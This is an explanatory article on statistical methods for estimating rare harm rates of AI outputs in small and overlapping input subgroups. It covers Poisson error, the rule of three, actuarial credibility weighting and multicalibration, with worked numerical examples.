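# Estimating rare-harm rates across subgroups of AI inputs with credibility weighting and multicalibration

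## Why are rare-harm rates for small subgroups so unstable?

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that meet a stated definition of harm, for a stated distribution of inputs. If a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 20 of them contain usable instructions for a crime, its rate for that harm is 20 per 100,000. Developers estimate such rates before and after they release a model. A single rate for the whole system is often too coarse, so it is natural to also estimate rates for subgroups, which are sets of inputs that share a property such as topic, language or type of user. Subgroups may overlap. For example, a medical question in Hindi from a seventeen-year-old belongs to at least three subgroups, based on its topic, its language and the user's age.

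*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models billions of queries every day, so even rare unsafe behaviour will occur once a model is in wide use. At a billion queries a day, one harmful output per million queries adds up to a thousand a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* warns that evaluators can easily miss a rare behaviour altogether, because they test on thousands of examples while a deployed model may process billions of queries daily.

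### What the rate refers to

Nobody can interpret a harm rate without knowing where the inputs came from and who decided that an output was harmful.

Inputs come mainly from deployment traffic, which is what real users send to the released system, and red-team sets, which are test inputs that people or models wrote or selected to elicit harmful outputs. The same model can have very different harm rates on the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on deliberately difficult prompts, which the company built around cases its existing models were handling badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead sampled user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response to each, and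 counted the bad responses. Their rates apply to ChatGPT conversations from a given window, excluding enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and a few other kinds.

The judge is the person or model that labels an output as harmful or not. Williams and colleagues froze grading instructions for each category of harm before measuring anything, and they describe their rates as outputs of that fixed, possibly imperfect procedure. Changing the judge changes the measured rate even when the system stays the same. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), two judge models labelled the same 1,448 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was produced under an instruction to use English and the other under an instruction to use the source page's language. GPT-4o labelled 50.3% of the English-instruction answers and 57.4%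 of the source-language-instruction answers as harmful, while GPT-5.5 labelled 48.7% and 54.1% as harmful.

Exposure is the amount of risk observed. A motor insurer counts it in policy-years, so ten cars insured for one year and one car insured for ten years both contribute ten. For an AI system, exposure is the number of labelled outputs, and the observed harm rate is the number of harmful outputs divided by the exposure.

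The other term is i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed. It means that every observation is drawn separately from the same distribution, like a ball taken from an urn and put back before the next draw. A uniform random sample of deployment traffic comes close to meeting this condition. Forty rewordings of one jailbreak are not independent, because if the first succeeds, the others probably will too. Their labels therefore carry far less information than labels from forty separate draws.

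Graded conversations are often not a random sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) observe in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. They show the effect on PRISM, a dataset in which users graded every response themselves. When they drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as others, the estimates were biased and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The bias persisted as the sample grew, because grading more responses reduces noise but doesn't correct for how they were selected.

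The arithmetic below assumes i.i.d. sampling and a judge that makes no mistakes. Even in this best case, the estimated rates for small subgroups are unstable.

### Why one overall rate is not enough

An overall harm rate is an average of the subgroup rates, weighted by exposure, so a small subgroup has little effect on it. Suppose one language makes up 1% of traffic and has ten times the harm rate of everything else. The overall rate is then only 9% higher than if that language were as safe as the rest, a difference few evaluators would notice.

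Published results show the same thing at larger scale. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, or 112 combinations, and gives one overall figure for each model and setting. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the prompts, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic explains in the accompanying text that most of this gap came from one area, illegal substances. A reader who saw only the two overall figures might conclude that the newer model was slightly worse in every area.

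A subgroup's harm rate can also change in the opposite direction from the average. In the bilingual comparison above, telling the model to answer in the page's language raised the pooled share of harmful answers. By both judges' ratings, the share rose in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but fell in Swahili, so an evaluator who applied the pooled result to Swahili speakers would get the direction of the change wrong.

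*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated moderation across languages, advises platforms to ask vendors for error rates per language and dialect instead of averages. It also recommends that regulators require performance by language in the risk assessments already mandated by European and British online-safety law. The advice is sound, but rare harms produce few harmful outputs to begin with, and each further division leaves fewer in each subgroup, which makes the rates harder to estimate.

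### The error depends on the number of events

Health statisticians have dealt with this for a long time, because deaths in a small population are also rare events. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, set out the method that the US National Center for Health Statistics uses. They treat the number of deaths, D, as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of infrequent events. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the standard error of the count is about √D. Dividing by D gives the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the random error as a fraction of the estimate:

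relative standard error ≈ √D / D = 1 / √D

The rate is the count of harmful outputs divided by the exposure, which is the number of labelled outputs. If the exposure is a known constant, the rate has the same relative error as the count. Two harmful outputs in 10,000 and two in 10 million give very different rates, but each rate has a relative standard error of about 71%. That error falls to 20% with 25 events and 10% with 100. Halving it takes four times as many events and so, at a given rate, four times as many labelled outputs.

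Even a fairly large count leaves a wide range of plausible rates. Kochanek and colleagues give the example of American Indian and Alaska Native girls aged one to four, whose death rate of 39.5 per 100,000 is based on 50 deaths and has a 95% interval of 29.3 to 52.1. They advise considerable caution with small numbers of deaths, by which they mean perhaps fewer than 100.

They apply this to complete counts as well as to samples. A register may contain every death in the country, but the total could have been different under the same circumstances. Likewise, if an AI developer labels every output from one month, the resulting harm rate is exact for that month. Kawano and colleagues define their target as the average over a fixed set of units, so they would see no sampling error in it. But the rate still has Poisson error as an estimate of next month's rate or of the system's underlying tendency,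 which is what most people want to know about when they ask whether a model is safe in Swahili.

### What zero events allow

The formula fails when D is zero, which is common for rare harms in small subgroups. In the single-turn tests of harmful child-safety requests in Anthropic's system card, three earlier Claude models have harmless rates of 100%, listed without a margin of error, while Claude Sonnet 5, at 99.95%, has a margin of 0.05 points. Taken literally, the 100% rates look certain. Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for confidence bounds fails when the count is zero.

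The usual replacement is the rule of three. After n independent trials with no event, an approximate upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate is 3/n. The derivation is short. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

So a subgroup with no harm in 10,000 labelled outputs could still have a true rate of 30 per 100,000, and one with no harm in 300 could have a true rate of 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* defines n as the number of opportunities for, or exposures to, the risk and restricts the rule to samples of at least 30.

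Medicine adopted the rule because doctors were reading too much into clean records. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths, or even zero complications, in the early years of keyhole surgery. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, applies the rule to subgroups of patients by age and sex. In its example, 6,000 patients take a drug for six months, a total of 3,000 person-years, and none has liver failure. The upper bound is one case per 1,000 person-years. If the background rate of liver failure is one per 100,000 person-years, the trial has excluded only rates more than a hundred times the background.

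AI evaluations have the same limit at larger sample sizes. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and if no failure appeared, the rule of three would still allow a rate thirty times the true one. The bound also applies only to the kinds of inputs sampled, however large the sample. OpenAI planted tempting but unauthorised targets in a set of very hard hacking problems and observed no attacks on them by GPT-6 Astra. The company wrote that this result did not establish how the model would behave elsewhere.

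### Two hundred identical subgroups

Suppose an evaluator divides deployment traffic into 200 non-overlapping subgroups and labels 10,000 outputs in each, two million in all. Every subgroup has the same true harm rate, 20 per 100,000, which is within the range that Williams and colleagues measured on ChatGPT traffic. The evaluator should expect an average of two harmful outputs per subgroup, with counts that vary according to the Poisson distribution.

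| Harmful outputs found | Observed rate per 100,000 | Expected number of subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 1 | 10 | 54 |
| 2 | 20 | 54 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 |
| 4 | 40 | 18 |
| 5 | 50 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 60 or more | 3 |

About 27 subgroups look perfectly safe. About three look at least three times as dangerous as they really are, and there is about a 96% chance that at least one does. The top and bottom of any ranking the evaluator publishes are therefore noise, and fresh samples the following month would probably put different subgroups there.

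Confidence intervals are of limited help. For a subgroup with two events, the method that Kochanek and colleagues use for small counts gives an interval from about 2 to 72 per 100,000, which reflects the uncertainty accurately but is nearly useless for a decision. For a subgroup with six events, the interval runs from about 22 to 131, which excludes the true rate of 20. An evaluator who checked only that subgroup would conclude, with apparent statistical support, that it was worse than the rest. This can happen even when the method works correctly, because a 95% interval occasionally misses the true rate, and with 200 intervals there are many chances for a miss.

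If one of the 200 subgroups has a true rate of 60 per 100,000, three times that of the others, we expect six events in it, but the chance of seeing six or more is only about 55%. Even when we do, we also expect roughly three subgroups with the ordinary rate to have counts that high, and we can't tell from the counts alone which subgroup has the higher rate.

The overall rate, by contrast, can be estimated fairly precisely. Two million outputs at 20 per 100,000 yield about 400 harmful ones, for a relative standard error of 5%. Getting each subgroup's error down to 10% would take 100 harmful outputs per subgroup, which means labelling 500,000 outputs for each and 100 million altogether. Even with OpenAI's resources, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four model releases. Labelling more outputs is worth doing where it is affordable, but it will seldom be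 enough to estimate the rate of a rare harm across many small subgroups.

### Two proposed remedies

Each estimate in the table uses only the subgroup's own labels, so survey statisticians would call it a direct estimate. Credibility weighting and multicalibration also use data from the other subgroups. Credibility weighting, which actuaries developed for small groups of policyholders, takes a weighted average of a subgroup's own rate and a steadier reference value, such as the overall mean. The subgroup's own rate gets more weight as the subgroup's exposure grows. Multicalibration, which comes from machine-learning research on fairness, requires a model's predicted rates to match the average outcome within every subgroup at every predicted level.

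*Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) combines credibility weighting with multicalibration, using credibility adjustments when correcting insurance premiums group by group. Its case study is motor insurance, where claims are recorded and the insurer knows each driver's group.

The 200 subgroups above have equal true rates by construction, so the best correction is to move every estimate all the way to the overall mean. An evaluator with real data does not know whether the true rates are equal, and is usually looking for the subgroup that is different. The question is whether credibility weighting and multicalibration, separately or combined, can turn such counts into subgroup harm rates that are good enough to report.

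## How does actuarial credibility decide how far to trust a small group?

Insurers have set prices from thin records for more than a century. An employer with thirty workers may have had two injury claims in three years, which is a poor guide to the fourth. The insurer also knows the manual rate, which is the average for a much larger set of similar employers, but that average ignores whatever is particular to this one. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a textbook chapter on pricing from past claims, traces the problem to Albert Mowbray, who asked in 1914 how large a payroll an employer needed before its own claims gave a dependable rate. In 1918 Albert Whitney proposed a weighted average for employers that fell short. Actuaries still use its form:

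estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × reference value

Z is the credibility factor, a weight between 0 and 1.

Such an estimate is biased for almost every group, because it pulls the group's own rate toward something else. Arthur Bailey, an American actuary quoted at length in Longley-Cook's *An Introduction to Credibility Theory*, defended this bias. An insurer revises thousands of rates at a time, so it can accept bias in individual rates in exchange for much smaller errors, as long as the whole set is right in the aggregate. An evaluator with 200 subgroups can make the same trade. The evaluator must still choose Z, which actuaries have done in two quite different ways.

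### The 1,082-claim standard

Limited-fluctuation credibility, the older method, gives a group full credibility (Z = 1) if its claim count has a high enough chance of landing close to the expected count. A common target is a 90% chance of landing within 5% of that count.

The number of claims this takes follows from the Poisson distribution. If the expected count is μ, its standard deviation is √μ. For large μ the distribution is close to normal, and a normal variable falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. So 5% of μ must be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

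0.05 μ ≥ 1.645 √μ, so μ ≥ (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

Longley-Cook reported in 1962 that actuaries frequently used 1,082 claims as their standard. This number does not depend on the claim frequency. Perryman had pointed this out thirty years earlier in *Some Notes on Credibility*, explaining that if accidents are half as frequent, an insurer needs twice the exposure for the same credibility.

The rarer the harm, the more labelled outputs an evaluator needs to reach a given number of events. At 20 harmful outputs per 100,000, reaching 1,082 events takes about 5.4 million labelled outputs in every subgroup. Loosening the tolerance to 10% lowers the standard to 271 events, which still takes nearly 1.4 million outputs per subgroup, about as many as Williams and colleagues analysed in total. Weighting harms by severity would raise the requirement. Perryman calculated that a stricter standard for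 car injury insurance would rise from 2,650 claims to about 15,500 once he allowed for variation in the size of claims.

For groups below the standard, actuaries used a square-root rule, Z = √(n / n_full), where n is the group's exposure and n_full is the exposure needed for full credibility. This rule keeps the random error from the group's own data constant. If σ² is the variance of a single observation, those data contribute Z² × σ²/n to the variance of the estimate, which equals σ²/n_full, the variance at full credibility.

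The rule works badly for finding dangerous subgroups. Suppose the overall rate is 20 harmful outputs per 100,000, and a subgroup has twelve in 20,000 labelled outputs, or 60 per 100,000. The subgroup has 0.37% of the 5.4 million outputs needed for full credibility, so Z, the square root of that share, is about 0.06 and the estimate is 22 per 100,000. Yet if the subgroup's true rate were 20, fewer than one in a thousand samples of this size would contain twelve or more harmful outputs. The rule gives this strong evidence little weight because it accounts only for noise in the subgroup's own rate. It doesn't include how much subgroups really differ, so it can't show whether the overall mean is a better guide.

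Actuaries knew this method had weak foundations. Perryman thought the square-root rule came from astronomy and engineering and that its principles did not apply especially well to insurance. Longley-Cook called the choice of probability and tolerance arbitrary and valued the standard mainly for making rate-setting consistent. The method is a reasonable way to keep premiums stable, but that is a different aim from making each group's rate as accurate as possible.

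### Weighing noise against real differences

The second method, greatest-accuracy credibility, aims to minimize expected error. American actuaries had long used the formula Z = n / (n + k), often choosing k by judgement, and it had worked well. Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived the formula without assuming a particular distribution of claims or of risks. The paper appeared in print in 1967 and is the usual starting point for the modern theory.

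Each subgroup has a true harm rate p. These rates vary around an overall mean m with variance τ², the between-group variance. The evaluator labels n outputs from a subgroup and observes a harm rate x. Even if p never changes, x varies from sample to sample. Its variance, averaged across subgroups, is σ²/n, where σ² is the within-group variance, the average variance of one label around its subgroup's true rate.

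The credibility estimate is Zx + (1 − Z)m, and its error splits into two parts:

Z(x − p) + (1 − Z)(m − p)

The first part is sampling noise. The second is the real difference between the subgroup and the average. Noise averages to zero whatever the true rate is, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their expected squares add up:

expected squared error = Z² σ²/n + (1 − Z)² τ²

Raising Z lets in more noise, and lowering it ignores more of the real difference. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives Zσ²/n = (1 − Z)τ², and therefore

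Z = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + k), where k = σ² / τ²

The constant k is the exposure, in labelled outputs, at which a subgroup's own rate and the overall mean get equal weight. It is larger when observations are noisier or when subgroups are more alike. Z, the weight on the subgroup's own rate, approaches 1 as exposure grows but never reaches it, so there is no threshold for full credibility.

Bühlmann's version treats all observation periods as the same size. In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended it to exposures that vary, such as a fleet with nine vehicles one year and fifteen the next. Their model, now the standard one, assumes that the variance of an observed rate is inversely proportional to its exposure. The formula stays the same, with n as the group's total exposure. *Topics in Credibility Theory* (Dean, 2005) gives the example of a health insurer whose policies cost 2,400 per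 person on average and whose k is 500 people. A client with 240 insured people had costs of 3,000 per person, so its Z is 240/740, or 0.32, and its estimated cost is about 2,595 per person. AI subgroups of any size can likewise share one k if exposure is measured in labelled outputs.

### The formula for rare harms

The formula is simpler for harm labels because each label is either yes or no. A label that is yes with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p when the harm is rare. The average within-group variance across subgroups is therefore about m, the overall rate.

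The between-group variance is easier to think about as a coefficient of variation, CV, which is the standard deviation of the true subgroup rates divided by m. Then τ² = (m × CV)², and

k ≈ m / (m² × CV²) = 1 / (m × CV²)

Multiplying both sides by m shows that Z reaches one half when a subgroup's expected number of harmful outputs reaches 1/CV². A CV of 1 means that true rates typically differ from the mean by as much as the mean itself, and the expected number needed is then 1. It rises to 4 for a CV of 0.5 and to 25 for a CV of 0.2.

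Suppose m is 20 per 100,000 and CV is 1, so k is 5,000. A subgroup with one harmful output in 1,000 has an observed rate of 100 per 100,000. Its Z is 1,000/6,000, or one sixth, and its credibility estimate is 33 per 100,000. The subgroup with twelve harmful outputs in 20,000 has an observed rate of 60 and a Z of 0.8, so its estimate is 52. The square-root rule gave an estimate of 22 for the same subgroup.

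The table gives the typical error per 100,000 at different exposures. Typical error is the square root of the expected squared error across subgroups. An evaluator who reported the overall mean for every subgroup would have a typical error of 20 in every row.

| Labelled outputs | Expected harmful outputs | Z | Typical error of own rate | Typical error of credibility estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
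| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 45 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 14 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 0.80 | 10 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

At 1,000 outputs, the credibility estimate is much better than the subgroup's own rate but only slightly better than the overall mean, so most of the improvement comes from disregarding the subgroup's own data. At 100,000 outputs, weighting makes hardly any difference. Weighting helps most at sizes in between, where the expected number of events in a subgroup is roughly one to four. These errors are averages over subgroups, and the estimate will usually be less accurate for a subgroup whose true rate is far above the mean.

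A Bayesian calculation gives the same estimates. Suppose the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, and the counts are Poisson. A subgroup's expected true rate, given its data, is then (1/CV² + events) / (k + n). With the numbers above, this is (1 + events) / (5,000 + n), as if the evaluator had seen one harmful output in 5,000 before labelling anything. One event in 1,000 gives 2/6,000, which is again 33 per 100,000. A subgroup with no events in 10,000 gets 6.7 per 100,000, although its observed rate is zero. A beta distribution for the true rates with binomial counts leads to the same formula. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an open textbook chapter that Dean first drafted, uses the term "exact credibility" for such matches.

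The Bayesian version requires an extra assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it also gives an interval. For one event in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 93 per 100,000, so the estimate of 33 is very uncertain. When the evaluator estimates m and k from the same data instead of fixing them beforehand, statisticians call the method empirical Bayes. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* shows that the formula is also the standard shrinkage estimator in random-effects regression, so ordinary statistical software can compute it.

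### Estimating k from the data

This section has so far treated k as known. Bühlmann remarked in 1965 that nobody had yet worked on the problem of estimating the two variances from observations. Dean sets out the estimators that actuaries have since adopted.

For insurance claims, actuaries usually estimate the within-group variance from how much each group's results change from period to period. An actuary who assumes Poisson counts can use the overall mean instead, but this shortcut can change the answer. In Dean's example of two contractors with insured trucks, it raises k from 2.1 to 4.4. If the outputs are independent, the shortcut is safer for harm labels, because the variance of a yes/no label depends only on its rate.

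The between-group variance is harder. Observed rates spread out more than true rates do, because noise adds to the spread, so the estimator subtracts the part that noise would produce. With R subgroups of sizes nᵢ, observed rates xᵢ, an overall rate x̄ and N outputs in total, it is

τ̂² = [Σ nᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² − (R − 1)σ̂²] / (N − Σnᵢ²/N)

If all subgroups have the same size n, this reduces to the sample variance of the observed rates minus σ̂²/n.

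With enough events, the estimator works well. In the earlier example of 200 subgroups with 10,000 outputs each, the average count was two. If all true rates are equal, the counts have a variance of about two, and subtracting the noise leaves about zero. If the true rates have a CV of 1, the variance is about six, which is easy to distinguish from two with 200 subgroups.

When counts are sparse, the subtraction can leave a between-group variance of zero or less. Suppose 20 subgroups have 1,000 labelled outputs each, and the judge finds four harmful outputs in all. If the four fall in different subgroups, the estimated variance is negative. If two fall in the same subgroup and the other two in separate ones, the estimated CV is about 1.4, k is about 2,700 and Z is 0.27. The estimated rate for the subgroup with two events is then nearly 70 per 100,000. Whether the evaluator reports any differences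 between subgroups therefore depends on where a single event falls.

With subgroups of equal size and the Poisson shortcut, the estimate can't be positive unless at least one subgroup has more than one event. If the true rates in this example follow a gamma distribution with a CV of 1, the chance that no subgroup has more than one event is about 57%. So the method would find no differences more than half the time, even though the differences are large.

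Dean advises replacing a negative estimate with zero, which makes Z zero and gives every group the overall mean, because the data contain no evidence of a difference. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* instead treats a negative result as a sign that the method can't supply the values it needs. This more cautious reading suits harm rates better. An insurer that sets Z to zero charges everyone in a class the same premium, which is often acceptable, but an evaluator who does so publishes identical rates for twenty subgroups, and readers may take them as evidence that the system is equally safe for all.

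Dean lists two other ways to get k, which are to use judgement or to choose the value that would have predicted best in the past, by comparing earlier credibility estimates with what happened next. A developer with labelled traffic from previous models could do the latter, if it assumes that subgroups differ about as much under the new model. With either method, it makes sense to show how much the estimate depends on k. For one event in 1,000, the estimate is 24 per 100,000 if CV is 0.5 and 56 if CV is 2. Dean says that a reasonable k usually serves about as well as a precise one, and that seems right for moderate errors, since doubling k from 5,000 to 10,000 only lowers the estimate from 33 to 27. But the credibility estimate is guaranteed to have the least expected error only when k is calculated from the true variances, and with a handful of events the estimated k can be wrong by much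 more than a factor of two.

When groups differ in size, the exposure-weighted average of their credibility estimates may not equal the overall rate. For Dean's two contractors, the overall rate is 0.625 claims per vehicle, but the estimates average 0.618. Using a mean weighted by Z instead of by exposure as the reference value makes the two exactly equal. Insurers need them to match so that premiums cover claims, and evaluators need them to match so that the subgroup rates agree with the published rate for the whole system.

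### What the model assumes

Ohlsson (2006), in *Credibility estimators in multiplicative models*, states the Bühlmann-Straub assumptions compactly. For harm rates they amount to the following:

- The subgroups are independent of one another, and their true rates come from one common distribution. In practice this means that they are exchangeable: before seeing any labels, the evaluator has no reason to expect one to be riskier than another.
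- The distribution is the same for large and small subgroups, so exposure is unrelated to risk.
- Given a subgroup's true rate, its observations are independent and have that rate as their mean, and the variance of an observed rate is inversely proportional to exposure.

These conditions are weaker than i.i.d. sampling from a single distribution. Subgroups may have different rates, and two outputs from the same subgroup are correlated because they share a true rate. Bühlmann noted that observations in a group need not even be independent given the group's true rate, if the actuary replaces σ²/n with the actual variance of the group's average. An evaluator whose labels come in clusters of near-duplicates could use the formula this way and get a smaller Z, but would need to know how strongly the labels in a cluster depend on one another.

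Insurance data don't fully meet the assumptions either, though they come closer than red-team sets because nobody chooses policyholders for their likelihood of crashing. The most common problem is that the true rate changes over time. Dean calls a constant true rate a major assumption that is easy to violate, because young drivers gain experience, firms introduce safety measures and traffic gets denser. Actuaries use trend factors to adjust old claims to current conditions before they apply credibility weights, and some models allow the true rate to change. Labels collected before an AI model is updated have the same problem, because the system they describe has changed.

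Claims from a catastrophe aren't independent, since one hailstorm can damage thousands of cars. Insurers generally remove catastrophe losses from the ordinary record and price them separately. Perryman described a similar split for large claims, with the first $1,000 of each claim in one pool and the excess in another. In his example, full credibility required 153,000 car-years for the combined rate, 69,000 for the ordinary part and 702,000 for the excess. The split lets insurers rely on smaller groups to estimate the ordinary part, but they need a much larger pool to estimate the excess. Harmful outputs from a jailbreak that spreads among users might also need a separate estimate, because a single cause can produce a burst of them.

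Dean warns that a large risk often varies more than the sum of many independent small ones, and so should get less credibility than the formula gives it. Dean also cautions that the formula minimises squared error in absolute terms, so an error of 2 counts the same for a group whose rate is 100 as for one whose rate is 0.1. This is a particular problem for rare events. Dean suggests working with logarithms, which turn the errors into percentages, but the logarithm is undefined for a subgroup with no events because its observed rate is zero.

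When groups are not exchangeable, actuaries can change the reference value. Ohlsson's example is Swedish motor insurance, where most of the roughly 2,500 car models have too few claims for a reliable rate. Drivers of different ages favour different cars, so a car model's claims partly reflect who drives it. Ohlsson therefore first predicts claims from the driver's age and other standard factors, then applies credibility weighting to each model's ratio of observed to expected claims.

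The same step would help an evaluator compare languages whose users ask about different topics. Suppose one language has 10,000 labelled outputs. Given its mix of topics, four would be expected to be harmful, but the judge finds six, a ratio of 1.5. Ohlsson's method counts the exposure double here because the expected rate is 40 per 100,000, twice the overall rate of 20. If the ratios have a CV of 1, k is still 5,000, so Z is 20,000/25,000, or 0.8, and the estimated ratio is 1.4. Multiplying that ratio by the expected rate gives 56 per 100,000. The plain formula, which pulls the estimate toward the overall mean, gives 47.

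Hierarchical credibility also uses data from related groups to estimate a small group's rate. Ohlsson's estimate for a Renault Megane, for example, is a weighted average of the Megane's own claims and the estimate for Renault, which is in turn a weighted average of Renault's claims and the overall mean. A new car model with no claims starts from its brand's rate. An evaluator could likewise start a newly supported language at the rate for related languages, if related languages have similar harm rates in the labelled data.

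## What does multicalibration require, and how much data does it take?

Credibility weighting gives each subgroup a single rate, and the standard model assumes that the subgroups are independent. Overlapping subgroups break that assumption, because a medical question in Hindi counts toward both the medical rate and the Hindi rate. Multicalibration handles overlap by making predictions for individual inputs. It starts from a predictor f, which gives each input x a probability f(x) that the system's output will be harmful. A subgroup's predicted rate is the average of f(x) over its inputs, and one input can count toward any number of these averages.

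### Three conditions on a predictor

Let Y be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let E stand for the average over the distribution of inputs. A predictor is calibrated if, among all inputs that get the same prediction v, the share of harmful outputs is v:

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v, for every predicted value v

Multiaccuracy looks at subgroups instead of predicted values. The average prediction in each listed subgroup S must equal the subgroup's harm rate:

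E[f(X) | X in S] = E[Y | X in S], for every S

Multicalibration requires calibration inside every subgroup:

E[Y | f(X) = v, X in S] = v, for every S and every v

Algorithms usually sort predictions into narrow bands, so in practice the last condition applies to each cell, which is the set of inputs in one subgroup whose predictions fall in one band.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a fairness requirement for predictions about people. They worried that a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low score, which may be right on average but too low for the members who would repay.

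To see how the conditions differ, suppose traffic is split equally among the four combinations of two languages and two topics. The table shows the true harm rates per 100,000 and the predictions of three predictors.

| Inputs | True rate | Overall mean | Languages swapped | Topic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A, recipes | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Language A, medicine | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Language B, recipes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
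| Language B, medicine | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The subgroups in this example are the two languages and the two topics. Predicting the overall mean for every input is calibrated, because every input gets 20 and the overall rate is 20. It is not multiaccurate, because 20 is too high for recipes and too low for medicine.

Swapping the two languages' rates gives the right average for each language and each topic, so the resulting predictions are multiaccurate. But they aren't calibrated, because the inputs predicted at 0 and those predicted at 40 both have a true rate of 20.

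Predicting the topic mean is both calibrated and multiaccurate. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) treats this combination as a useful middle option. But these predictions are not multicalibrated, because within language A, the inputs predicted at 10 have a true rate of 0 and those predicted at 30 have a true rate of 40. In this example, only the true rates are multicalibrated.

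Whether an estimate is multicalibrated depends on which subgroups the evaluator lists. If the list contains only the two languages, the overall mean is multicalibrated, even though the harm rate differs threefold between topics. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore want the list to include every sufficiently large subgroup that a simple computation can identify, such as one defined by any combination of four attributes.

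### Finding a bad cell and correcting it

The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with a prediction of 1/2 for every input, or with an existing predictor, and divide the range of predictions into bands.
2. Go through the cells, skipping any that hold only a tiny share of their subgroup. Compare each cell's average prediction with its harm rate, as estimated from labelled data.
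3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift every prediction in the cell by the gap, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no cell fails, then replace the predictions in each band with their average.

When subgroups overlap, correcting the predictions for one can miscalibrate them for another. An insurer that puts each policy in exactly one class doesn't have this problem. In the example, suppose the algorithm starts by predicting the overall mean for every input. Both languages pass the calibration check. The algorithm then lowers the prediction for recipes to 10 and raises it for medicine to 30, which makes both languages fail at both levels. Four more corrections, one for each combination of language and level, bring the predictions to the true rates.

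The process must end because every correction moves the predictions closer to the true probabilities. In the example, the sum of squared errors over the four parts starts at 800 and falls to 600, 400, 300, 200, 100 and then 0. In general, each correction reduces this sum by at least a minimum amount that depends on the tolerance and the size of the cell. The sum can't go below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove that multicalibrating an existing predictor barely reduces its overall accuracy.

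The example assumes that the algorithm knows each cell's true rate, but an evaluator has only labels. If none of a cell's 1,000 outputs were harmful, the algorithm would move that cell's predictions toward zero. Reusing the labels is also risky because each correction changes which inputs fall in which cell, so later checks depend on the noise in earlier ones. To limit this dependence, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used a technique from differential privacy. Their algorithm submits its current guess for a cell and gets back a new estimate only if the guess is clearly wrong.

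### Does a table of subgroup rates need it?

Multiaccuracy is enough for a table of subgroup rates, without multicalibration, because the table has one number per subgroup and multiaccuracy is the condition that those numbers are right. The predictor with the swapped languages would produce a correct table, with 20 for each language, 10 for recipes and 30 for medicine.

The same predictor would be unreliable for individual inputs. If a developer applied a stricter safety filter to every input with a predicted rate above 35, the filter would cover medical questions in language B, where the actual rate is 20, but not those in language A, where it is 40. Hansen, Devic and colleagues, in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, give a similar example from content moderation, where hate speech may stay on the platform if a toxicity score is too low for posts that mention a minority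 group.

Totals over a new mixture of inputs can also be wrong. If medicine grew from half of language A's traffic to 90%, the true rate in that language would be 36. The swapped predictor would still give 20, and the topic means would give 28. A multicalibrated predictor gives the right total for any new mixture that changes only the weight of each cell, so researchers hope to use it to apply results from one set of inputs to another.

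Multiaccuracy is enough for an evaluator who only wants to publish subgroup rates. Multicalibration is worth the extra data it requires when someone will act on individual predictions or reweight them to estimate the rate for a different mix of inputs.

### The cost in samples

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established how much data that takes. Its measure of error adds up the miscalibration at each predicted value within a subgroup and takes the worst subgroup:

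error = max over S of Σᵥ | E[1{X in S, f(X) = v} · (v − Y)] |

The term 1{…} equals 1 for inputs that meet the condition and 0 for others. When the number of subgroups may grow as ε shrinks, about ε⁻³ i.i.d. samples are necessary and sufficient to reduce this error to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The original algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same error measure, required about ε⁻⁷ samples.

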